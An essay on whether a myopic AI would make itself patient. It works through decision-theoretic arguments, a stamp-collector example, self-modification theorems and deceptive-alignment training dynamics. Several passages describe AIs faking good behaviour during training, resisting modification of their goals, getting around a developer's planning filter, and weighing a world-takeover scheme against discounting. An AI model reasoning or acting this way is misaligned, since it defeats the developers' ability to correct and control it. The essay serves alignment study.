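# Would a short-horizon AI make itself patient? The reflective-stability argument for myopia and its exceptions

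## Horizons, episodes and the choice to change one's own preferences

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions by ranking their expected outcomes. Its horizon is the last date whose outcomes count in that ranking. A short-horizon agent, which much of the AI literature calls myopic, might give no weight to anything that happens after the end of the day, or after the end of its current task. Saying that an agent "cares" about a date means only that outcomes on that date carry weight when it chooses.

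Some agents can also change themselves, by rewriting their own code or building a successor to replace them. A short-horizon agent could use that ability to become patient, which means giving weight to outcomes after its present horizon. It generally has no reason to, because the benefits of patience come after that horizon, when it no longer cares about outcomes, but there are more exceptions than one might expect.

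People who work on AI safety ask whether a short-horizon AI would stay that way because a short horizon removes several motives for deception. According to *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 post that collects reasons why an AI might come to care about the long term, an AI that cares about the period after its training can try to manipulate the training itself, for instance by behaving well only to limit how much training changes it. An AI with no stake in that period has little reason to hide, wait or guard its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, describes a test in which developers honestly offer an AI full control over its own training in a sealed container, and the AI understands that abusing the offer will probably stop them from releasing it. An AI that wants only the reward for its present task should take the reward anyway and so reveal its motive, provided it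 believes the offer, which Redwood Research grants it may not. But Redwood Research also doubts that such a motive lasts. Myopic goals give an AI less reason to preserve them, so even weak long-term goals might win out once the AI reflects on what it wants, which would make the safety benefit temporary.

*Non-myopia stories* uses a stamp collector as its running example. The collector is an imaginary AI that learns by reinforcement learning, in which a training process scores behaviour with a number, the reward, and strengthens behaviour that scores well. At the end of each day, the collector receives a reward for the stamps it collected that day. Suppose for now that the training has had the obvious effect, and the collector cares about the stamps it has by midnight and nothing after that.

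### Weights on time

The usual way to write such a preference down is as a weighted sum. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, take the reward that an agent expects at each time step if it follows a given plan, multiply it by a weight for that step, and add up the results:

V(plan) = w(1)·R(1) + w(2)·R(2) + w(3)·R(3) + …

Here R(t) is the expected reward at step t and w(t) is its weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the ranking of plans. R reflects what the agent expects to happen, and w reflects how much it cares about when things happen.

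The collector has a hard cut-off, with a weight of 1 on every hour until midnight and 0 on every hour after. An agent can also be short-sighted through steep discounting. It multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so the weights are 1, γ, γ², and so on.

A cut-off and a discount factor are easy to confuse, because they can produce the same behaviour in everyday choices. Suppose that at noon the collector can spend the rest of the day buying stamps, which brings in 10 by midnight, or writing to dealers, which brings in 2 by midnight and 50 tomorrow. With a cut-off at midnight, the comparison is 10 against 2. With a daily discount factor γ, it is 10 against 2 + 50γ, so writing to dealers wins when γ exceeds 0.16. (*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar forked test environment, where the agent changes branches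 at γ = 0.5.) An agent with γ = 0.1 therefore buys stamps, just as the cut-off agent does. If the dealers instead offer 500 stamps tomorrow, the discounting agent values writing to them at 2 + 50 = 52 and switches, while the cut-off agent would not switch for any number of stamps tomorrow. A discounting agent has no strict horizon. *POMRL* and similar work use an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten for γ = 0.9, but this is a rule of thumb, and a large enough reward beyond it can still change the agent's choice. The rewards at stake in self-modification can be very large, since a change of preferences may affect everything an agent does from then on.

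A third source of short sight is the boundary of an episode, the stretch of actions over which a training process adds up reward and for which it reinforces the agent. An episode can be a game of chess or one conversation with a user. For an agent that wants only the reward of its present episode, the boundary works as a cut-off. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this in a design where the agent works in a closed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. Any power the agent might gain in the outside world would come too late to change its rewards for that episode. The paper adds that the agent has to believe this. If its model of the world allows that a tricked operator could walk out and somehow alter the reward, the design no longer removes its reason to seek outside power.

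The stamp collector's episode is one day, so both kinds of boundary fall at midnight. In real training, it can be much less clear where an episode ends.

### How far an agent looks ahead

An agent's horizon is part of its preferences. Its planning method determines how far ahead it computes consequences, and this planning depth can be shorter or longer than the horizon.

A chess program may search only a few moves ahead even though only the result of the game counts. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses a measure of how much depth a task needs, the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead to act optimally through to the end. Engineers sometimes reduce the depth on purpose. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent is evaluated with one discount factor but plans with a smaller one, because a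 planner that looks far ahead with an inaccurate model of the world fits its plans to the model's errors. Intermediate planning discount factors work best, and the best value rises as the model improves.

It can go the other way too. The stamp collector might forecast next week's auction in great detail, and give it no weight.

An agent that cares about next year but plans only one day ahead has an ordinary reason to modify itself to plan further ahead, because doing so will better satisfy the preferences it already has. Those preferences stay the same, so the agent doesn't become more patient. From outside, though, this change could look much like an increase in patience, since in both cases an AI that used to make short plans begins to make long ones.

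### Short-term training and short-term preferences

So far we have assumed that the collector has a short horizon. But rewarding an AI every midnight doesn't necessarily produce one that doesn't care what happens after midnight.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his 2023 report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith imagines a model that learns to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could end up with the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time, which may earn just as many coins in those ten minutes as the narrower goal. Training corrects the model only for what happens within the ten minutes, so in this case it pushes the model neither to care about what happens afterwards nor to stop caring. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected anything for its effects a trillion years out but still produced some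 people who think about such spans.

*Non-myopia stories* suggests that training might favour the long-term goal. "Maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today" because it doesn't specify an end time, and training may be somewhat biased towards simple goals. This is a plausibility argument, and the post doesn't measure how strong the bias is.

Even more short-sighted training methods do not guarantee a short-sighted AI. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that considers only the reward for the next action during training and relies on an overseer's approval of that action for foresight. Redwood Research sees some promise in the method but warns that it could just as well produce an AI with a jumble of other drives as one that cares only about its current action. The label "myopic" can also mislead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward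 Functions* (2024) describes a video recommender that is myopic on paper but whose target is watch time over the whole session. It learns which sequences of videos keep people watching, and that depends on what happens after the current recommendation.

The same caution applies to a discount factor in training code. It may express a preference for early reward. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), it can also represent an unknown stopping time or serve to make learning more stable. Lattimore and Hutter mention that 1 − γ can be read as the agent's chance of dying at each step. An agent that expects to die soon and one that doesn't care about next week may act the same way today, but they would respond differently to an offer of a longer life.

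A commenter under *Non-myopia stories* raised a more basic objection, that the training regime wouldn't produce a stamp maximizer of any kind, only a system that repeats the sorts of behaviour that led to stamps in the past. Another commenter replied that training will favour a system that can plan, because it will beat one that has to wait for experience. The question about self-modification presupposes a planner, since a system that doesn't rank its options by expected results can't rank being patient above staying as it is. What follows is about agents that do rank their options this way, and how closely any actual AI fits that description is a separate and harder question.

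### Changing oneself as one more action

An agent of this kind can treat self-modification as part of an ordinary action. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) splits every action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the decision rule or the utility function (the measure of how good an outcome is) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing the rule or function it already has, and it values every option, including the drastic ones, with the same kind of weighted sum.

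The sum doesn't specify whether the agent scores the future by its current preferences or by the ones it will have then. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Their "hedonistic" agent scores the future by the preferences it will have then, so it switches at once and gets a perfect score. Their "ignorant" agent scores by its current preferences but predicts the future as if its own behaviour would not change, so it is indifferent to the switch and might make it by accident. Their "realistic" agent also uses its current preferences, but it foresees that a successor with a guaranteed maximum will play worse chess. Because it currently wants to win, it doesn't switch.

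Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi knows he would be content with the killings after taking the pill, but he refuses it because he makes the decision according to his present preferences.

The realistic rule is the one that gives the stamp collector's question a definite sense. Write the in-horizon gain of a self-modification as

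G = V(change) − V(stay)

where both values use the agent's present preferences. For the collector, G is the number of stamps it expects by midnight if it makes the change, minus the number it expects by midnight if it stays as it is.

A faster routine for searching auction sites is an example of a change that has nothing to do with patience. At nine in the morning, installing it takes an hour and loses the collector 3 stamps, but the routine finds 8 extra stamps before midnight, so G = 5 and the collector installs it. At ten in the evening, installing it loses 2 stamps and leaves time to find only 1 extra, so G = −1 and the collector doesn't install it. In either case the routine would be just as useful the next morning, but the stamps it would find then are counted in neither V(change) nor V(stay).

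### Approving of a trait and insisting on it

Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. For example, wanting paperclips is reflectively stable in an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips, because such an agent tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition. A trait is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it approves of keeping it, even if the agent would also approve of dropping it. Yudkowsky's example of a trait that is consistent but not stable is being content with any good-enough result.

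The words "in some regard" matter in this definition because an agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. The stamp collector could be stable in its wish for stamps and still be ready to replace its search routine. Yudkowsky also notes that readers tend to hear "stable" as praise, though a paperclip maximizer that stays a paperclip maximizer is both stable and bad.

For an agent that picks whatever scores highest, a trait is reflectively consistent if no change that drops it has an in-horizon gain above zero, and reflectively stable if every such change has a gain below zero. The two differ only when a change has a gain of exactly zero. The agent is then indifferent, and an accident, a tie-breaking rule or a nudge from someone else could decide whether it changes. Exact ties would be rare for most traits, but they are a serious possibility with a hard cut-off, which gives every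 later consequence zero weight, however large it is.

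## Why a short-horizon agent gains nothing by becoming patient

The argument that a short-horizon agent has no reason to become patient rests on five premises:

1. The agent scores every possible change by its present preferences.
2. It correctly predicts what each change would lead to, including how it would behave afterwards.
3. Its horizon is a fixed date.
4. Before that date, becoming patient makes no difference except by diverting effort to later outcomes.
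5. Nobody pays the agent for the change or punishes it for staying as it is.

If all five hold, the in-horizon gain from becoming patient, G = V(change) − V(stay), is zero or negative.

The proof is short. Write v(p) for the value of a plan p by the agent's present preferences, which count only outcomes before the horizon. If the agent stays as it is, it carries out the plan with the highest v of all the plans open to it. Call this plan p\*. A patient version would choose by a different standard and might settle on another plan, p′. But it chooses from the same list of plans, and each plan has the same results before the horizon whichever version carries it out. So p′ can match p\* but can't beat it:

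V(change) = v(p′) ≤ v(p\*) = V(stay)

If the change itself costs anything, the left side is smaller still.

Each premise rules out a way the agent might gain from becoming patient. An agent that judged a change by the preferences it would have afterwards could approve of almost any change. An agent that mispredicted its own behaviour could become patient by mistake. If the agent's horizon moved forward with time, its later versions would want different things from its present version. If someone offered the agent stamps today in return for becoming patient, those stamps would count in V(change).

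The horizon also has to be set by the actual date rather than by a clock reading. A collector that cared about the stamps it had when a particular clock showed midnight could gain time by stopping the clock. One online proposal, for an AI that earns money for a single day and then shuts itself off, tries to prevent this with a space probe. The developers would launch the probe ten years in advance, and it would broadcast the time with a cryptographic signature that the AI couldn't easily fake.

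The premise about diverted effort implicitly assumes that the patient version has the same skills and speed as the present one. Suppose instead that the collector plans carelessly, and the patient version would think longer and so find a few more stamps today. V(change) might then be higher than V(stay). But the extra stamps would come from better planning, and the collector would do at least as well by improving its planning without changing its preferences.

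### The stamp press

Suppose the collector will get 100 stamps today if it stays as it is. A patient version would spend much of the day building a printing press, which would leave it with 60 stamps today and 10,000 tomorrow. The collector gives today's stamps a weight of 1 and tomorrow's a weight of 0, so

V(stay) = 1 × 100 = 100

V(change) = 1 × 60 + 0 × 10,000 = 60

and G = −40. The collector refuses.

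The patient version would disagree with this decision, because it would weight both days equally and score its own plan at 10,060. But the collector, like Gandhi with the pill, decides by its present preferences, and by those it does better to stay unchanged and have 100 stamps than to become a contented successor with 60.

The loss depends on when the change takes effect. If the press reduces the collector's total by 40 stamps, spread evenly over the 24 hours, the collector loses 20 stamps if it changes at noon and fewer than 2 if it changes at 11 p.m. If the change takes effect only after midnight, the collector gets 100 stamps by midnight either way, so it has nothing to gain or lose from the change.

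The loss also depends on how patient the new version would be. Suppose it gives tomorrow's stamps a weight of w, and ignore whatever it could collect tomorrow without a press. It builds the press if 60 + 10,000w > 100, or w > 0.004. Below that value, it acts today exactly as the present collector would, and G is zero. Above it, G drops to −40. So a small increase in patience may lose the collector no stamps today, because it doesn't change what the collector does today, but the collector still has no reason to make the change.

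### The objection that a capable AI would remove the limit

In a 2019 online discussion, one participant proposed making advanced AI systems short-sighted so that they could be tested safely. Developers would give the AI a steep discount, set by a half-life, which is the delay over which the value of a result falls by half. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might see that a ten-minute phone call would start a scheme to take over the world and yield octillions of paperclips in about half a year. With a short enough half-life, it would value those paperclips so little that it wouldn't make the call. The developers could lengthen the half-life gradually as they grew more confident that the AI was safe.

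Another participant objected that any competent AI would notice an artificial limit thwarting its goals. The AI would probably experience the limit as akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) and would work to fix it.

The reply was that the discount is part of the AI's goals, not a constraint on them. An AI that cares about results now won't make itself more patient, because it would then get fewer results now.

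Which of them is right depends on where in the AI the limit sits. Imagine a second stamp collector that wants as many stamps as possible over all time, but whose developers have added a filter that deletes any plan that pays off after midnight. On an ordinary day it may act just like the original collector, but it has a reason to remove its limit. Suppose it would collect 100 stamps today and 100 tomorrow with the filter, and 60 today and 10,000 tomorrow without it. Removing the filter would raise its total from 200 to 10,060, which is better by the preferences it already has. This collector is in something like the position of a person with a weak will, so the objection applies to it. The filter might still hold, because a plan to remove it would pay off after midnight and so be deleted. But the developers would then be relying on the filter to catch every such plan from an AI that has a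 motive to get around it.

The original collector has no such motive, as it doesn't want tomorrow's stamps.

So the reply is correct about an AI with short-sighted preferences, but the objection is correct if the AI has long-sighted preferences and someone has restricted its planning.

The objector also worried that a short-sighted AI wouldn't serve its makers' long-term interests and that something better at optimizing would eventually replace it. The reply was that this has no bearing on whether the AI would itself remove the discount. The objector accepted that the two points were separate but still suspected a connection, and admitted they couldn't state it clearly.

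The worry about replacement may well have some merit. The collector's owner might want stamps next week, and would then have a good reason to replace the collector with a patient one. The 2019 proposal itself had developers lengthen the half-life over time. But people make these changes for their own purposes, and the five premises concern only what the agent has reason to do. So even if no short-horizon AI would make itself patient, short-horizon AIs might not remain common.

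### A prize of 10^30 paperclips

The 2019 proposal included an estimate of how short the half-life would have to be. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10^27 grams. If we add a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of being left undisturbed, taking over the world is worth roughly 10^30 paperclips, which is close to 2^100. Each half-life of delay halves this value, so after 100 half-lives it is worth about as much as one paperclip now. According to the estimate, the AI won't try to take over the world if its fastest way of doing so takes more than 100 half-lives, which is 100 seconds for a half-life of one second.

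A prize of N paperclips that arrives after a delay t is worth N × 2^(−t/h) to an AI with a half-life of h. The scheme in the example takes half a year, or about 182 days. With a half-life of one day, the prize's value halves 182 times, to far less than a trillionth of a paperclip. With a half-life of one week, it halves only 26 times, to about 10^22 paperclips, so the AI makes the call. The AI's decision changes at a half-life of a little under two days.

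The estimate depends only weakly on the size of the prize. If the prize were a million times larger, the limit would rise only from about 100 half-lives to about 120. The number of paperclips the AI gives up to start the scheme matters just as little. If the AI makes one paperclip a second and loses 600 by spending ten minutes on the phone, the limit falls to about 90 half-lives. If it gave up only a thousandth of a paperclip, the limit would be about 110.

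This argument fails if the agent has to give up nothing at all. As one commenter pointed out, an AI that can start a long plan to take over the world without giving anything up will do so. Discounting makes the distant payoff very small but never zero, so the agent still prefers it to no payoff.

The estimate also breaks down if the AI believes that some prizes have no practical upper limit or involve no delay. The same commenter imagined an AI that sees a 0.0001% chance of using a galaxy's worth of resources to send 10^30 paperclips back in time. The expected prize is 10^24 paperclips, and no discount applies if they arrive in the present. The commenter also imagined the AI creating a parallel universe with so many paperclips that the discount for any ordinary delay wouldn't offset them. The suggested remedies were to build the AI to believe that such things are impossible and to cap its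 utility at, say, 10 paperclips. With the cap, a scheme that takes ten half-lives is worth less than a hundredth of a paperclip, however well it goes. The commenter thought a system with several of these safeguards probably wouldn't destroy the world, but called the assumptions behind each safeguard shaky.

The most doubtful input is probably the length of the fastest scheme. The half-year in the example is an illustration, and a more capable AI might need much less time. The estimate also assumes that all the paperclips come at the end of the scheme, but power that an AI gains along the way might yield some long before then.

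But the estimate concerns whether a discounting AI would pursue a distant prize, not whether it would make itself more patient. Suppose a collector has no cut-off but multiplies the value of tomorrow's stamps by 0.1. It scores the press at 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 and ordinary collecting at 100, or a little more if it counts tomorrow's ordinary stamps. It therefore builds the press without changing its preferences. If it multiplied tomorrow's stamps by 0.001 instead, it would score the press at 70 and refuse to build it. It would also refuse to turn itself into a collector that would build the press, because it would score that outcome at 70 too.

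A large enough prize can thus lead a discounting agent to invest in the future, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to change how much it cares about the future. The proof above still applies if v(p) counts all outcomes, weighted by the agent's present discount, because the patient version's plan still can't score higher than the best plan available. This assumes that the agent's later versions will stick to the best plan. They will if the discount factor is constant, since the relative weights of any two dates then stay the same as time passes, but they may not under other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting.

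### What Everitt and colleagues prove

Omohundro made a more general version of the argument earlier, in 2008. He argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Everitt and colleagues set out to formalize this argument mathematically and find where it fails.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the discount factor is a constant that the agent can't alter, so becoming patient has to be represented as a change of decision rule, for example to one that builds a press. A midnight cut-off can be represented as a utility function that returns zero for everything after midnight. Everitt and colleagues deliberately let the agent make any change to itself at any moment, which real systems can't do. If an agent with unlimited access to its own workings declines to use it harmfully,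 an agent with less access will have fewer opportunities to do harm.

The table applies the reasoning of their hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents to the choice between staying unchanged and becoming a collector that builds the press and weights both days equally.

| Agent | Preferences it scores by | Whose later behaviour it predicts | V(change) against V(stay) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
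| Hedonistic | Those it will have after the change | Either version's | 10,060 against 100 | Becomes patient |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | The unchanged collector's | 100 against 100 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present ones | The patient version's | 60 against 100 | Stays as it is |

The hedonistic collector prefers patience when that is the only change on offer, but with a free choice it would adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than this. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whether or not it has any stamps. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, that total is 10. In the worst case they describe, the agent cares only about surviving to go on enjoying its score, and might be hard to stop. A hedonistic agent that started out short-sighted could therefore end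 up with a strong interest in the future, though not by comparing today's stamps with tomorrow's.

The ignorant collector expects 100 stamps whether or not it changes itself, but the true figure after the change is 60. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to every self-modification, including those that would damage it.

For the realistic agent, the theorem is roughly as the stamp example suggests. If the agent starts with a decision rule that is optimal by the realistic measure, every rule it later hands control to will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first rule would have chosen.

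The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose today's rule chooses optimally, and one of its choices is tomorrow's rule. A candidate that would act badly after some observation the agent might make tomorrow has a lower expected value than the original rule, because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero. Today's rule therefore won't pick that candidate. Tomorrow's rule must choose optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to the day after.

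Hibbard had earlier shown only that one of the best policies for such an agent leaves it unmodified. This much weaker result also holds for the ignorant agent, because an agent that is indifferent to changing loses nothing by staying the same. Everitt and colleagues show that all of the realistic agent's best policies are harmless in this sense, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. However, harm is measured by the original utility function. Under a midnight cut-off, every action after midnight scores zero, so the theorem does not restrict what the collector becomes then.

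The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. A later rule might contain terrible instructions for a situation the agent expects never to arise, and the agent would have no reason to remove them. For example, the collector could accept a rule to collect stamps all day in every case it considers possible, but to build a press if it receives a message it considers impossible. This could matter a good deal if the collector is wrong about what is possible.

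Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations depend on what it does in the world and never on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but here it has the same effect as the premise that nobody rewards the agent for becoming patient. It rules out an owner who inspects the collector's code at noon and hands over stamps if it has become patient, and a dealer who trades only with collectors that will still care about the deal next week. The utility function can't depend on the modifications themselves either, so the agent neither likes nor dislikes being patient as such.

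Finally, the model assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it and what those changes would do. Everitt and colleagues consider relaxing this assumption an important next step. A present-day AI system might not know how further training would affect its preferences, and if it is wrong about that, it could accept a change it would reject if it were well informed.

They describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", and the same is true of the stamp collector's refusal. The result isn't specific to short horizons. By the same reasoning, a realistic agent whose utility function would otherwise shift as it learned would modify itself to stop learning new values. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploring lowers its expected score. Whether an actual AI would stay short-sighted therefore depends mainly on whether the premises are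 true of it, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### Consumers who pay to become patient

Becker and Mulligan (1997), in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference*, model consumers who spend resources and effort on becoming more patient, by reducing their discount on future utilities. This seems at first to contradict the argument above. They use the model to explain how wealth, mortality, addictions and uncertainty affect people's patience, and claim that most of the evidence they discuss on consumption, savings and inequality is consistent with its predictions.

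The difference is in which preferences the consumer uses to judge the investment. This is easy to see in a closely related model from Galperti and Strulovici's *Anticipations and Endogenous Present Bias* (2015), a draft they mark as very preliminary. A person divides a lifetime income between consumption now, consumption later and an effort to imagine the future more vividly, which gives future well-being a larger weight. The person chooses consumption and effort together to maximize a sum that already contains the larger weight. Galperti and Strulovici call this a "meta-preference". One part of the benefit of effort is the increase in the discount factor multiplied by the future utility it applies to, which they identify as the effect that Becker and Mulligan rely on.

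Suppose a person expects 100 units of utility today and 100 tomorrow, and gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5. The total is 100 + 50 = 150. By giving up 10 units today, the person can raise that weight to 0.9, but nothing else about tomorrow changes. With the new weight, the total is 90 + 90 = 180, which looks like a gain of 30. With the present weight of 0.5, the total is 90 + 50 = 140, a loss of 10. The apparent gain comes entirely from giving more weight to the same tomorrow.

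This is close to how the hedonistic agent reasons, and it is odd in a similar way, because the choice depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. If the person expects tomorrow to be bad, at −100 units, the total is 100 − 50 = 50 before the investment and 90 − 90 = 0 after it, with the new weight. The same person would now turn down the investment, and might even give up some utility to become less patient, since bad prospects lower the total less when they have less weight. With fixed weights, the position of zero doesn't affect how the person ranks ways of spending the two days, because adding the same amount to every day's utility raises every plan's total equally. Once the person is also choosing the weights, moving zero can reverse the decision.

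Becker and Mulligan may still be right about people. A person can have good reason, by their present preferences, to become more patient. Someone who already wants a comfortable old age but finds it hard to picture might take a course in financial planning to give it the attention they already think it deserves. Like the collector with the filter, this person has preferences that extend further into the future than their plans do. If this is what people are doing when they invest in patience, the investment serves preferences they already have, so it isn't an exception to the argument about short-horizon agents.

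The word "patience" covers both cases, so they are easy to confuse. Skog (2001), in *Theorizing about patience formation*, describes patience as involving the ability to make prolonged efforts towards future goals and to consider long-term consequences. He then proposes to call a person patient to the extent that future consequences motivate their actions. By that definition, better foresight makes people more patient only if what they foresee affects what they do.

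The evidence that Becker and Mulligan cite doesn't show which preferences people use when they decide to invest. Their model and that of Galperti and Strulovici both link wealth to patience, but that link could arise either because wealthy people judge the future by the preferences they hope to acquire or because they can better afford to correct a shortcoming they already regret.

Galperti and Strulovici assume that a person who makes no effort still gives the future some weight, so nobody in their model is fully myopic. The stamp collector is fully myopic, so a more vivid forecast of tomorrow's 10,000 stamps would help it only if the forecast led it to more stamps before midnight.

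## Why a short-horizon agent does not resist becoming patient either

The proof above shows that a short-horizon agent can't gain anything within its horizon by becoming patient. But the agent resists the change only if it would lose something within that horizon, and the proof doesn't show that it would. If the gain is zero, the agent has no motive either to become patient or to stay short-sighted.

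For example, G = 0 if the stamp collector schedules a change that will make it patient at one minute past midnight. If a dealer who wants a long-term customer offers it one stamp today for agreeing to the change, G = 1 and it agrees. If agreeing takes time in which it could have collected one stamp, G = −1 and it declines. Neither the 10,000 stamps that a patient collector could print the next day nor a catastrophe that day would affect its choice.

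A patient agent has much more to lose. Take a collector that weights today and tomorrow equally and expects 10,060 stamps from its printing press. If someone made it care only about the current day, it would collect 100 stamps today and 100 tomorrow, a loss of 9,860 by its present preferences. It would give up thousands of stamps to prevent that change. *Deceptive Alignment* (2019) makes the general point that an AI has an incentive to avoid modification if its objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because afterwards it might no longer pursue that objective.

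The collector does put up some resistance before midnight. If it became patient at noon, it would lose 20 stamps, so it blocks the change if doing so takes only as long as collecting 3 stamps. After about 10:12 p.m., becoming patient would lose it fewer than 3 stamps, so it lets the change happen.

When G is exactly zero, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it keeps its present preferences unless something else scores higher, it stays short-sighted. If it picks at random among the tied options, it will probably change, since only one of them leaves it the same and there may be thousands that make it different after midnight. Very small considerations can also break the tie. If the scheduled change has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking effect in the morning by mistake, the expected loss is 0.04 stamps and the collector declines. If the change has a similar chance of speeding up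 its searches this afternoon, it might accept.

Over a long period, this lack of resistance could matter more than the lack of a motive to become patient. Suppose each day's collector cares only about its own day, and there is a 1% chance each night that some accident makes it patient. If it never changes back, the chance that it is still short-sighted after a year is under 3%. It might well not change back, because once it is patient it has a reason to resist becoming short-sighted again.

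### Satisficers and maximizers

A satisficer is an agent that is content with any result above some threshold. According to Yudkowsky, it may approve of building a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected value, because it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer will often choose to become a maximizer, rather than merely approve of the change. A maximizer gets at least as much expected value as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless other agents penalize maximizers. So if a satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its threshold but can easily rewrite itself, its simplest option may be to become a maximizer and find the strategy that way.

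A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, is about to face a coin toss on a game show. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss. Armstrong later concluded, in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), that satisficers aren't reflectively consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximizers.

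Another commenter objected that this depends on where the threshold is. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the tenth is worth nothing to her. She expects 8.5 either way, so she is indifferent between staying as she is and becoming an agent that wants the tenth.

The stamp collector is most like this capped version of Sally. It gives no weight to stamps after midnight, just as she gives none to paperclips beyond the ninth. Under the five premises, its short horizon is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because the collector would neither gain nor lose from some changes that remove it. In this respect, a short horizon is somewhat sturdier than a threshold on expected utility, which an agent like Sally has a positive reason to abandon.

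A third commenter worried less about what satisficers become than about the helpers they build. A satisficer might build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and the helper might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had what it wanted. The stamp collector could do the same. Suppose it writes a program to buy stamps, and adding an instruction to stop at midnight would take a minute. The collector gets about four stamps an hour, so it leaves the instruction out because it would lose 0.07 stamps by adding it and gain nothing from the program stopping at midnight.

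### Training that lengthens the horizon

In these examples the agent decides whether to change, but it has no such choice during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts an AI's parameters in whatever direction improves its score, whether or not the AI would choose the change.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that gradient descent could lengthen an AI's horizon even if training rewards only short-term results. *Non-myopia stories* retells the argument using an AI that collects stamps. Suppose training rewards stamps of every colour, but the AI has learned to want only blue ones. It collects 50 blue stamps a day and picks up 20 others along the way, so its reward is 70. It could collect 100 stamps a day by buying every colour, but only 30 would be blue.

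Now suppose gradient descent makes the collector care about blue stamps on all future days. If it understands how its training works, it can see that its low score will lead training to change its taste in stamps. So it buys every colour for now and waits until it can collect blue stamps freely. Its reward rises from 70 to 100, and gradient descent reinforces the longer horizon.

Hubinger considers lengthening the AI's horizon a short and simple modification. The AI can already reason about how to reach its goals, so training only has to extend those goals further into the future. To correct the goals themselves instead, training would have to build in a full description of what it rewards or direct the AI to its own understanding of what training rewards, and Hubinger expects either to take many small corrections. Once the horizon is long, an AI that wants blue stamps and one that wants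 paperclips behave the same way in training, so training does little more to change what the AI wants.

The short-sighted collector won't prevent any of this. To avoid an update tonight, it would have to score well today by buying every colour, which would leave it with 30 blue stamps instead of 50. The benefit would come after midnight, so

V(resist) = 30

V(not resist) = 50

and it carries on buying blue stamps. This lack of resistance is much of what makes a short-horizon AI attractive to developers, because they can correct its taste in stamps without a struggle. But the same lack of resistance lets the training lengthen its horizon.

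It is much less clear how often this would happen. Gradient descent works in small steps, and a small increase in patience may not improve the score. Suppose the collector would lose 1,000 blue stamps over the following days if the training changed its taste. Protecting that taste means giving up 20 blue stamps today, so it's worth doing only if the collector gives later days a weight above 0.02. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.01 changes neither its behaviour nor its reward. Unless an AI's behaviour responds more smoothly to small changes than the collector's does, its patience would have to reach the threshold by chance or through some other bias in the training.

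Critics in online discussions have also argued that if the AI already understands what the training rewards, directing its goals to that understanding may be as easy as extending them into the future. They add that an AI that has first learned from large amounts of text may grasp what its developers want well before it has any goals that reach beyond an episode, and would then have no wrong goal to protect. Hubinger grants that an AI that plays along for the sake of later goals has to do extra reasoning at every step, which counts against such an AI if the training favours speed.

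If goals without an end date are simpler, training may be biased toward them, and that bias could make a short-horizon AI patient. Hubinger also argues that training has more ways to produce an AI that plays along in pursuit of a long-term goal, because almost any long-term goal would do, while an AI that wants exactly what training rewards must have one particular goal. Both arguments concern the biases of machine learning, which Hubinger says researchers don't understand very well. One commenter under *Non-myopia stories* knew of no demonstration of long horizons arising without a process that selects among AIs across episodes, but another pointed to a simple learning system that sometimes cooperated with its own past self.

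Developers can also lengthen the horizon directly by summing reward over a month instead of a day. Even then, training puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about anything after the month ends. In a June 2026 interview, one AI safety researcher said that reinforcement learning runs "over a week at most" and predicted that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-range goals.

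### Small mistakes that grow

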